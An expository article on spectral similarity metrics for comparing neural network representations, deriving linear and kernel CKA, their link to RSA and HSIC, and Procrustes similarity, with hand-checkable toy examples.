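# Spectral similarity metrics for neural network representations: what they sum, and what preprocessing changes

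## Comparing two networks on the same inputs: covariances and singular values

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, for every input. The activations of one layer make up the network's internal representation of that input. Two networks that perform a task equally well may still represent the same input quite differently. Representational similarity metrics compare the activations of two networks on a common set of inputs and return one score, which for most metrics runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (equivalent).

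*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that such a score might help answer, including whether networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random starting weights, which layers correspond in two different designs, and how much the training data matters. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls one group of these tools spectral metrics. They use singular values, a list of numbers that describes how strongly the activations of the two networks vary together.

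### Why units do not line up

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we shuffle the units and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. This is a problem for the most direct way to compare two networks, which is to pair unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and add up the differences. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that this distance between a network and its shuffled copy is above zero in all but very special cases. Pairing units also fails when the layers have different widths. If one has 512 units and the other 768, 256 units have no partner.

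One could first search for the best pairing of units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this on four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely over a large set of photographs. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. When no two units could share a match, some matches became much worse. The researchers guessed that one network might use six units to cover a range of features, such as human faces, where another uses five, leaving the sixth with an almost unrelated match. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, gave similar results.

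They concluded that groups of units in different networks span common subspaces, while the individual units inside those subspaces differ. This was early work on a single architecture, but a later result on language models is consistent with it. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a test across five independently trained copies of GPT-2 in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for universality. So a useful metric has to compare combinations of units and find the right combinations itself.

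### The matrices

The activations of one network layer on n inputs form the activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second network, run on the same inputs in the same order, gives a matrix Y. Both matrices have n rows, but their widths, d columns for X and p for Y, may differ. If a layer produces a grid of values for each input, as layers in image networks do, one can flatten each grid into a single row.

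Next, we centre each matrix by subtracting from every column its mean over the inputs. A unit whose activation is 5.0 for every input is no more useful for distinguishing inputs than one whose activation is always zero, and centring makes their columns identical. From here on, X and Y are the centred matrices.

The cross-covariance matrix is then

C = XᵀY / (n − 1).

The matrix C has d rows and p columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the covariance, across the inputs, between unit i of the first network and unit j of the second. The networks don't need to have equal widths or a shared ordering of units. Shuffling the units of the first network reorders the rows of C without changing their contents.

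A second route goes through the inputs. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entries are the dot products between the activation vectors of every two inputs, so it records which inputs one network treats as alike. YYᵀ does the same for the other network, and the two tables have the same size whatever the widths. One can lay one over the other and check whether large entries fall in the same places. The two routes meet in an identity that Kornblith and colleagues use:

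tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = sum of the squared entries of XᵀY.

The left side multiplies each entry of one Gram matrix by the corresponding entry of the other and sums the products. The right side is a sum over all pairs of units. For dot products, comparing how two networks arrange the inputs is therefore the same calculation as comparing how their units covary.

### Singular values as covariances of matched directions

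For two layers of a thousand units each, C has a million entries. The singular value decomposition summarizes them with at most a thousand nonzero singular values.

A list of weights a, with one weight for each unit of the first network, defines a direction in that network's activation space. A list b does the same for the second network. The weighted sums Xa and Yb give each input's position along these directions. Each list must have length 1, meaning that its squared weights sum to 1, because otherwise doubling the weights could raise the covariance between Xa and Yb without limit. The first singular value, σ₁, is the largest covariance that any pair of directions can produce. The second, σ₂, is the largest covariance among pairs whose directions are at right angles to those already used in each space. The remaining singular values are defined the same way, until the narrower network has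 no directions left.

In symbols, with r for the smaller of the two widths,

C = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … + σᵣaᵣbᵣᵀ, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ ≥ 0,

and the covariance between Xaⱼ and Ybₖ is σₖ when j = k and zero otherwise. Wang (2026), in *Regularized Estimation of Spatial Patterns*, derives this for a quite different purpose, that of finding out which patterns of sea temperature in the Indian Ocean go with which patterns of rainfall in East Africa. At the maximum, the two directions satisfy Cb₁ = σ₁a₁ and Cᵀa₁ = σ₁b₁. Substituting one equation into the other gives CCᵀa₁ = σ₁²a₁, so a₁ is an eigenvector of CCᵀ, and σ₁² is its largest eigenvalue. Wang traces the method to the psychologist Tucker, who in 1958 used it to relate two batteries of tests. The zero covariance between unmatched directions is not an extra demand on the search; as *A Unified Parallel Algorithm for Regularized Group PLS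 Scalable to Big Data* (2017) notes, it follows automatically from the solution.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) apply the same decomposition to neural networks. They first divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation, then average the covariances of the matched pairs into one score.

A singular value is the covariance between the two networks along a pair of matched directions, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. It is therefore large only when the networks are well correlated along those directions and both vary a good deal along them. A small singular value can come from a weak correlation between high-variance directions or a perfect correlation between low-variance ones, and the singular values alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

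### From a list to one number

A metric has to return a single score, so it needs a rule for collapsing the list. Three rules are standard, and each is a norm, that is, a measure of the overall size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm squares the singular values, adds the squares and takes the square root. The nuclear norm adds the singular values as they stand. The spectral norm keeps the largest and ignores the rest. Two made-up lists are enough to pull them apart:

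| Norm | Rule | List (4, 3) | List (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 5 | 5 |
| Nuclear | σ₁ + σ₂ + … | 7 | 5 |
| Spectral | σ₁ | 4 | 5 |

The lists have equal Frobenius norms. The nuclear norm is larger for the pair of networks with two moderately strong directions in common, and the spectral norm is larger for the pair with a single very strong one. The Frobenius norm is also easier to compute, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix and needs no decomposition. None of the indexes in the overview by Kornblith and colleagues uses the spectral norm.

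The three norms can't serve as similarity scores on their own because they depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation of one network by ten makes all three norms ten times larger, although nothing of interest has changed. Metrics therefore divide by some measure of the size of each network's activations, and they differ in both the norm and the divisor they use.

### What a metric ignores

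A metric is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either network's representations leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) arrange the relevant transformations in a hierarchy in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, and three of them matter most for spectral metrics.

A quantity is invariant to rotation and reflection if replacing X by XQ doesn't change it whenever QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Such a Q rotates or reflects the cloud of inputs in activation space, preserving every distance and angle within it. Shuffling the units is a special case. The singular values of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY have this invariance. Replacing X by XQ and Y by YR, where RᵀR is also the identity, turns XᵀY into Qᵀ(XᵀY)R, which changes the matched directions but not the singular values.

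Invariance to uniform rescaling means that X and cX get the same score for any positive number c. Such rescaling preserves angles and multiplies all distances by c. Dividing by each network's size ensures this invariance.

The last and broadest is invariance to invertible linear maps, under which X and XA count as equivalent for every invertible matrix A. Such a map can stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another, as well as rotate, so it generally doesn't preserve distances or angles.

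Researchers disagree about whether a metric should ignore that much. One argument that it should is that the next layer can undo the map. If the activations change from X to XA and the following weights from W to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) tests this on a hidden layer and the linear classifier that follows it. All predictions stayed the same, and the classifier's raw outputs changed by at most about 0.000015, but the cosine similarities between the inputs' hidden representations changed substantially. Nielsen and colleagues add a theoretical argument. In a broad class of models that includes many language models and image classifiers, two models with exactly the same output probabilities must have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the representations span the whole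 space.

Kornblith and colleagues argue against metrics that ignore invertible linear maps. Their practical objection is that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a map can turn almost any activation matrix into any other, so these metrics give all of these representations the same score. Their deeper objection is that scale affects training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network goes on to learn. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to end up with similar large-variance principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction is a real property of the representation.

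The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what a later layer could extract and the other about what the network emphasises. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) accordingly treats a measure's invariances as part of what it means. According to *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), rescaling each unit by its own factor leaves the result of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) unchanged, but it changes the result of any measure that is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling.

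### Three small networks

An example small enough to check by hand makes the disagreement concrete. Take four inputs and three patterns of activation across them:

- u1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- u2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- u3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The first pattern separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, the second separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, and the third separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. Each pattern has mean zero and length 1, and the dot product of any two is zero, so the patterns are uncorrelated.

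Three networks, each with two units, combine these patterns. Network A has the units 3u1 and u2, network B has 3u1 and u3, and network C has 3u3 and u2. Their activation matrices, side by side, are:

| Input | A: 3u1 | A: u2 | B: 3u1 | B: u3 | C: 3u3 | C: u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
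| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Each network has one strong pattern and one weak one. The strong pattern has three times the amplitude of the weak one, so it has nine times the variance, or 90% of the network's total.

A and B share only the strong pattern u1. The product AᵀB has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are (9, 0). A and C share only the weak pattern u2, and the singular values of AᵀC are (1, 0). B and C share u3, which is weak in B and strong in C, and the singular values of BᵀC are (3, 0). Dividing these unscaled cross-products by n − 1 = 3 would turn the 9 into a covariance of 3 and the 1 into ⅓, but it would not change a normalised score, because the same factor appears in the score's divisor and cancels.

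A shares exactly one of its two patterns with B and one with C. Which pair is more alike depends on whether a pattern's strength counts as part of the representation. If it does, A and B are nearly the same and differ only in a faint pattern, while A and C have little in common. If only a pattern's presence counts, because a later layer could amplify it by any amount, the two pairs are equally similar. A metric that is invariant to all invertible linear maps is unaffected by the factor of 3, so it treats the pairs as equally similar. Metrics that are invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling are affected by it, to a degree that depends on the norm and the divisor.

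The best-known of these metrics is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which uses the squared Frobenius norm. On centred activations, it equals an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Kernel CKA replaces the dot products in the Gram matrices with another measure of similarity between inputs. Procrustes similarity uses the nuclear norm. Gröger and colleagues classify it as a "geometric" metric, but it uses the same singular values. CCA equalises the variance of all directions before comparing them, and its variants SVCCA and PWCCA try to limit the influence of low-variance directions. We can work out algebraically what each metric sums, but we need empirical evidence to judge whether the sums are informative. That evidence comes from simulations with a built-in right answer, controlled tests on trained networks, and large comparisons of existing models, where the right answer isn't known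 beforehand.

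## What the squared Frobenius norm adds up

Linear CKA starts from the squared Frobenius norm of XᵀY, the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. For centred data, we can write this number as a sum over pairs of units, matched directions, pairs of inputs or pairs of principal components. The sum over pairs of principal components is the most useful for predicting which pairs of networks will score highly, but we need the other three to derive it. Below, ‖M‖ means the Frobenius norm of M, and tr(M) is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

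### Four ways to write one number

Start with the units. XᵀY is n − 1 times the cross-covariance matrix C, so squaring its entries and adding them gives

‖XᵀY‖² = (n − 1)² × the sum of cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)² over all pairs of units.

Squaring removes the sign, so two units that move in opposite directions contribute as much as two that move together. Josse and Holmes (2016), in *Measuring multivariate association and beyond*, warn that the meaning of the sum depends on how the data were preprocessed. For instance, scaling every unit to variance 1 makes it a sum of squared correlations.

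To get from units to matched directions, we need the fact that the squared entries of any matrix M add up to tr(MᵀM). This holds because each diagonal entry of MᵀM is the sum of squares of one column of M. The singular value decomposition expresses XᵀY as a sum of terms sₖaₖbₖᵀ, where sₖ = (n − 1)σₖ because we have not divided by n − 1. The directions aₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so when we multiply out MᵀM, all the cross terms vanish and only the terms sₖ²bₖbₖᵀ remain. Each bₖbₖᵀ has trace 1. Therefore

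‖XᵀY‖² = s₁² + s₂² + … + sᵣ².

We have already met the sum over inputs, but without a proof. The proof uses another property of the trace. For any two matrices P and Q whose products in both orders exist, tr(PQ) = tr(QP), since both sides add up the same products PᵢⱼQⱼᵢ. The squared norm is also tr(MMᵀ) = tr(XᵀYYᵀX), and moving the final X to the front turns this into tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). If K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are the two Gram matrices, then

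‖XᵀY‖² = tr(KL) = the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all pairs of inputs.

The last step works because L is symmetric. A pair of inputs raises the total if its dot products in the two networks have the same sign, and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

Finally, we can break each Gram matrix into principal components:

K = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …, L = μ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + μ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here uᵢ lists the positions of the n inputs along principal component i of the first network, rescaled to length 1, and λᵢ is n − 1 times the variance along that component. The vⱼ and μⱼ are the same quantities for the second network. By the trace rule, tr(uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ) = (uᵢ·vⱼ)², so

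‖XᵀY‖² = the sum of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² over all pairs of components.

The factor (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the overlap of the two components. It equals the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along them and lies between 0 and 1. A pair of components contributes heavily only if its overlap and both variances are large. Kornblith and colleagues use this formula to compare CKA with CCA, which adds up the overlaps without weighting them by the variances.

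We can check this with the three small networks from the previous section. Network A has the units 3u1 and u2, B has 3u1 and u3, and C has 3u3 and u2.

| Sum over | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of units | 9² + 0² + 0² + 0² = 81 | 0² + 0² + 0² + 1² = 1 |
| Matched directions | 9² + 0² = 81 | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| Pairs of inputs | 4 × (6.25 + 4 + 5 + 5) = 81 | 4 × (6.25 − 5 + 4 − 5) = 1 |
| Pairs of principal components | 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

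The line for inputs has a factor of 4 because each of the four rows of the Gram matrices gives the same subtotal. For A and C, the positive and negative products almost cancel.

The choice between these sums also affects how much computation is needed. With 500 units per network and 50,000 inputs, filling a 500-by-500 table of covariances takes far less computation than filling a 50,000-by-50,000 table of input similarities (a Gram matrix). With wide layers and few inputs, the Gram matrices take less.

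### Linear CKA and why it stays between 0 and 1

Linear CKA removes the dependence on the scale of the activations by dividing by what each network would give if we compared it with itself. Since ‖XᵀX‖² = λ₁² + λ₂² + …, we get

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) = [sum of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)²] / [√(sum of λᵢ²) × √(sum of μⱼ²)].

The score can't be negative because the numerator is a sum of squares. It is zero only when every unit of one network has zero covariance with every unit of the other.

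To find the upper limit, we can treat K and L as vectors with n² entries each. The numerator tr(KL) is the dot product of these vectors, and their lengths are ‖K‖ and ‖L‖, which equal ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the ratio is at most 1. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, as Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) note in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. The score is 1 only if one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Dot products determine the shape of a cloud of points up to rotation and reflection, so two networks with a score of 1 arrange the inputs in the same shape, possibly at different sizes.

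All three networks have λ = (9, 1), so the divisor is √82 × √82 = 82. A and B score 81/82 = 0.988, and A and C score 1/82 = 0.012. B and C, which share a pattern that is weak in one and strong in the other, score 9/82 = 0.110.

The strong pattern has nine times the variance of the weak one, but it gets 81 times the weight when it is strong in both networks. A shares 90% of its variance with B and 10% with C, but its similarity scores are above 0.9 with B and below 0.1 with C. Adding the singular values without squaring them would favor the strong pattern less.

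Differences in strength can lower CKA more than differences in content. A fourth network D has the units u1 and u2 at equal strength, so μ = (1, 1). A and D contain the same two patterns, and their CKA is (9 + 1)/(√82 × √2) = 0.78. A and B have only one pattern in common, but their CKA is 0.988.

Duplicating a unit can produce the same effect without changing the scale of any unit. If network A contained nine identical copies of u2 instead of one, the next layer could divide its weights among the copies and compute the same function as before. But the variance of that pattern would rise from 1 to 9, the score with B would fall from 0.988 to 0.70, and the score with C would rise from 0.012 to 0.08. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that, in general, both scaling and duplication reweight the patterns that enter the centred Gram matrix. It also proves that two networks can match under its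 own weaker definition of alignment with a linear CKA below 1. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one considers the number of units devoted to a pattern to be part of the representation.

The index is much older than its use on neural networks. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, presented the RV coefficient as a measure of how similar two configurations of the same n points are, and credited it to Escoufier's work of 1970 and 1973. On centred data, its formula is the one above. Kornblith and colleagues note this equivalence, and also that the index is equivalent to Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. According to Josse and Holmes, RV stands for "R-Vector", a version of the correlation r for groups of variables. With a single variable on each side, RV equals r² rather than r, so two one-unit networks whose activations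 correlate at 0.7 score 0.49. Food scientists have used RV to compare tasters' descriptions of products with chemical measurements of them.

### From dot products to distances

Neuroscientists were already using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, when CKA came into use for neural networks. In RSA, the analyst makes a table for each system, with a similarity or distance for every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines RSA generally in terms of two functions. The inner function compares two inputs within a system, and the outer function compares the lists of entries below the two tables' diagonals. Because these functions can vary, RSA is a family of methods, and only some of them agree with CKA.

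The connection between them starts from the squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j, which is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Double centring subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry of a table, then adds back the mean of the whole table. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j. It leaves −2K unchanged, because K comes from centred activations and its rows and columns already have mean zero. The same happens in the other network, and the two factors of −2 cancel in the cosine.

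RSA gives the same score as linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, double-centres both distance tables and compares them by their cosine. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) argued that people who study neural representations had overlooked this connection. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) extended the result to any kernel and acknowledged that mathematicians working on other problems had already published essentially the same result. Josse and Holmes had included it for the RV coefficient in their survey, eight years before Williams's first note.

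The equivalence requires double centring the distance table itself, because subtracting a mean from the activations leaves all distances unchanged. The cosine must also cover the whole table, including the diagonal. The diagonal is zero in a raw distance table but not after double centring, so dropping it changes the score. The equivalence doesn't apply when the outer function is Spearman's rank correlation, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggested.

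On the small networks, the choice makes a large difference:

| Comparison of squared distances | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Double-centred tables, cosine (= linear CKA) | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Raw tables, cosine | 0.995 | 0.555 |
| Entries below the diagonal, Pearson correlation | 0.979 | −0.664 |

Squared distances are never negative, so the raw cosine stays well above zero even for networks with almost nothing in common. Williams gives an example with three inputs in two dimensions where CKA is 0 and the raw cosine is about ⅓, the lowest possible value for three points in the plane. Pearson correlation subtracts one overall mean from each list of squared distances instead of the row and column means. Ecologists call this the Mantel coefficient, and Josse and Holmes identify the lack of double centring as its main difference from RV.

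Four inputs are an extreme case, and on real data the methods can agree fairly well. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured alignment in many small parcels of the human cortex with both CKA and Pearson RSA, and the scores correlated at 0.91 across parcels. But CKA gave relatively higher scores in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and relatively lower ones in early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components, as the weights λᵢμⱼ would lead us to expect. The correlation also doesn't show how much the two methods' scores differ in size.

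### Replacing the dot product with a kernel

The sum over pairs of inputs requires only a similarity for each pair, so we can replace the dot product of activations with a kernel. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) for some transformation φ of the activations into a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. We never need to compute φ, because the kernel gives the dot products directly.

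Centring still has to happen, and we can do it on the table. If we subtract the mean feature vector from φ(xᵢ) and φ(xⱼ) and multiply out their dot product, we get Kᵢⱼ minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean. This is double centring again. In matrix form it is HKH, where H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and adding up gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

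HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

We need only two copies of H because centring a second time changes nothing (HH = H). Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the cross-covariance operator, which holds the covariances between one network's features and the other's. The Hilbert-Schmidt norm extends the Frobenius norm to infinitely many dimensions and is still the square root of the sum of squared singular values. With dot products as the kernel, HSIC is ‖C‖², the sum of squared covariances between units.

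These singular values can also be computed from n-by-n matrices. From here on, let K and L be the centred tables, HKH and HLH. Each has a square root, a symmetric matrix K^½ with K^½K^½ = K. By the trace rule,

tr(KL) = tr(K^½L^½L^½K^½) = ‖K^½L^½‖²,

so the squared singular values of K^½L^½ add up to tr(KL). For dot products, K^½L^½ and XᵀY have the same nonzero singular values. To see this, write X as UΛ^½Vᵀ, where the columns of U are the patterns uᵢ, the columns of V are the corresponding directions in activation space, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ. Then K^½ is UΛ^½Uᵀ. Replacing X by K^½, and Y by L^½ in the same way, swaps only the outer rotations of the product. The singular values of KL itself are different numbers, and their squares don't add up to tr(KL).

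HSIC depends on the scale of the kernel, so it needs a divisor just as the linear sum does. Kernel CKA is

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

The normalisation matters a lot in practice. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random weights. For each layer, they found the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 22.2% with linear HSIC. Both metrics have the same numerator, but linear HSIC has no divisor, so a layer with large activations can score highly against every other layer. This probably accounts for much of the gap.

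### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

If every covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is zero, the networks have no linear relationship, but they may still be related. For example, suppose network D has units u1 and u2, network E has a single unit u3, and their linear CKA is 0. If u3 is twice the product of u1 and u2 on every input, E's activations can still be calculated from D's.

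For a large class of kernels, known as universal kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. (This is true of the underlying distribution. In a finite sample, the usual estimate is above zero even for unrelated networks.) The usual choice is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ sets how quickly it falls, and so how much small distances count relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues set ℓ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which keeps the score the same if all activations grow by a common factor.

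The median distance in D is 1. The RBF CKA between D and E is 0.17 with ℓ = 1 and 0.54 with ℓ = 0.4. The kernel detects the relationship, but the score depends heavily on ℓ, which the analyst chooses.

The nonlinear information disappears at either extreme of the bandwidth. When ℓ is very large, exp(−Dᵢⱼ/2ℓ²) is close to 1 − Dᵢⱼ/2ℓ². Double centring removes the 1 and turns the squared distances back into dot products, so the score approaches linear CKA, which is 0 for D and E. When ℓ is very small, each input is similar only to itself, so the kernel table approaches the identity matrix. Two networks that both keep all inputs distinct will have nearly the same table and a score near 1, however differently they arrange the inputs. A high RBF score at a small bandwidth is weak evidence of similarity on its own.

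In the layer-matching test, RBF CKA was right 80.6% of the time when ℓ was 0.2 times the median distance, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear kernel by default. The similar results are reassuring for their networks, but layer matching depends only on which layer scores highest, so it gives little evidence about whether the scores themselves agree.

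The equivalence with RSA also holds for the RBF kernel. Williams points out that this kernel corresponds to a table of distances 2 − 2k(x, x′), which rise with the original distance and then level off. RBF CKA is thus a centred form of topological RSA, a recent method that flattens large distances to emphasise which inputs are close together. If we instead double-centre ordinary Euclidean distances, rather than squared ones, and take the cosine, we get the square of the distance correlation. Its population value, unlike that of RV, is zero only under independence.

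These methods developed in separate literatures. Kornblith and colleagues trace the normalised index to Cristianini and colleagues in 2002 and Cortes and colleagues in 2012, who wanted to choose good kernels for learning algorithms. The earlier version, kernel-target alignment, takes the cosine of two kernel matrices without centring them. The later version centres them first. *Unsupervised Feature Selection via Self-Supervised HSIC and Elastic Net Regularization* explains that centring makes the result less dependent on the origin of the feature space. Josse and Holmes remark that the machine-learning work on kernels made no connection with the RV literature, although the two used very similar significance tests. Kornblith and colleagues' contribution in 2019 was to apply the index to hidden layers and to argue that a metric for comparing them should take the scale of directions into account.

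### One score, many possible overlaps

A sum over pairs of components doesn't reveal which pairs supplied it. All of the following pairs of networks have a linear CKA of exactly 0.5:

| First network | Second network | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 direction | 1 direction | Positions along the two directions correlate at 0.71 |
| 2 directions of equal variance | 2 directions of equal variance | 1 direction, perfectly |
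| 10 directions of equal variance | 10 directions of equal variance | 5 directions, perfectly |
| 1 direction of variance 5 and 25 of variance 1 | The same variances | Only the direction of variance 5 |
| 2 directions of equal variance | 8 directions of equal variance | Both directions of the first network |

In the fourth pair, the shared direction carries 5/30, or 17%, of each network's variance, but it contributes 25 of the 50 units in the divisor because the divisor adds squared variances. In the last pair, the second network contains everything in the first, but the score is still 0.5 because the six extra directions increase the divisor without adding to the numerator.

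Josse and Holmes discuss a similar case, in which two data tables share two strong dimensions and one table also has many unrelated variables. RV tends to be small there. They contrast it with the Lg coefficient, which divides each Gram matrix by its largest eigenvalue only. Extra dimensions don't change that divisor as long as none is stronger than the strongest existing one, so Lg remains relatively high. They also note that measures based on canonical correlations may do better than RV when the variables that correlate most have small variances.

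Examining the terms before the final sum recovers some of the lost detail. Kornblith and colleagues multiply each pattern uᵢ of the first network by the Gram matrix L of the second. The first network's own Gram matrix scales uᵢ by λᵢ without changing its direction. If L scales uᵢ by a similar amount and barely changes its direction, the two networks represent that pattern similarly. Each pattern contributes λᵢuᵢᵀLuᵢ to the numerator of CKA, so this procedure shows how much each one adds to the score.

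They applied it to two image classifiers trained from different random initial weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Gram matrices acted alike on the patterns with the largest variance, but there were far fewer of these patterns than dimensions in the activations. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, roughly one per class.

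## Adding singular values without squaring them

Linear CKA squares the singular values of XᵀY, so a shared pattern with nine times the variance of another gets 81 times the weight. Procrustes similarity adds the singular values without squaring them, so the same pattern gets only nine times the weight. Their sum, the nuclear norm, arises from aligning one network's representations of the inputs as closely as possible with another's, using only rotations and reflections.

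### The best rotation

Suppose for now that X and Y have the same width. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q, with QᵀQ equal to the identity, that minimises ‖X − YQ‖². Q can rotate or reflect, and we call both "rotation" below. Each row of X − YQ is the difference between an input's position in the first network and its rotated position in the second, so ‖X − YQ‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of these differences.

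Multiplying out the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ).

Rotating Y doesn't change its norm, so ‖YQ‖ = ‖Y‖ and only the last term depends on Q. To make that term as large as possible, we substitute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + sᵣaᵣbᵣᵀ and use the trace rule:

tr(XᵀYQ) = s₁(b₁ᵀQa₁) + … + sᵣ(bᵣᵀQaᵣ).

Each bracket is the dot product of bₖ and Qaₖ. Both vectors have length 1, so the bracket is at most 1 and the whole trace is at most s₁ + … + sᵣ. A rotation that turns every aₖ into bₖ reaches this limit. Such a rotation exists because the aₖ are at right angles to one another and so are the bₖ. Therefore

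smallest ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊,

where ‖·‖₊ stands for the nuclear norm. Schönemann published this solution in 1966. In the usual notation XᵀY = USVᵀ, the best rotation is VUᵀ. The lemma in Williams and colleagues prints it as UVᵀ, which is the inverse rotation, although their proof arrives at the correct one.

The three small networks, A (3u1 and u2), B (3u1 and u3) and C (3u3 and u2), each have a squared norm of 10. No rotation can improve the alignment of A and B, so their squared distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 9 = 2, which comes from the mismatch between u2 and u3. For A and C, it is 10 + 10 − 2 × 1 = 18. For B and C, the best rotation swaps C's units to match 3u3 with B's weak u3, which gives 10 + 10 − 2 × 3 = 14.

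The formula also works when the matrices have different widths. Padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros changes neither the norms nor the nonzero singular values, so the result is the same without it. Williams and colleagues had recommended either padding the matrices or reducing them to a common width with principal component analysis. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that neither step is necessary.

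### Procrustes similarity

The distance grows with the scale of the activations, so we divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm first. The smallest squared distance is then 2 − 2s, where

s = ‖XᵀY‖₊ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

is the Procrustes similarity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, tr(XᵀYQ) can't exceed ‖X‖ ‖YQ‖, so s is at most 1. It reaches 1 and 0 under the same conditions as linear CKA, so the two metrics differ only in between.

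| Networks | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, sharing the strong pattern | 0.988 | 0.9 |
| A and C, sharing the weak pattern | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| B and C, sharing a pattern that is weak in B and strong in C | 0.110 | 0.3 |
| A and D, sharing both patterns at different strengths | 0.78 | 0.89 |

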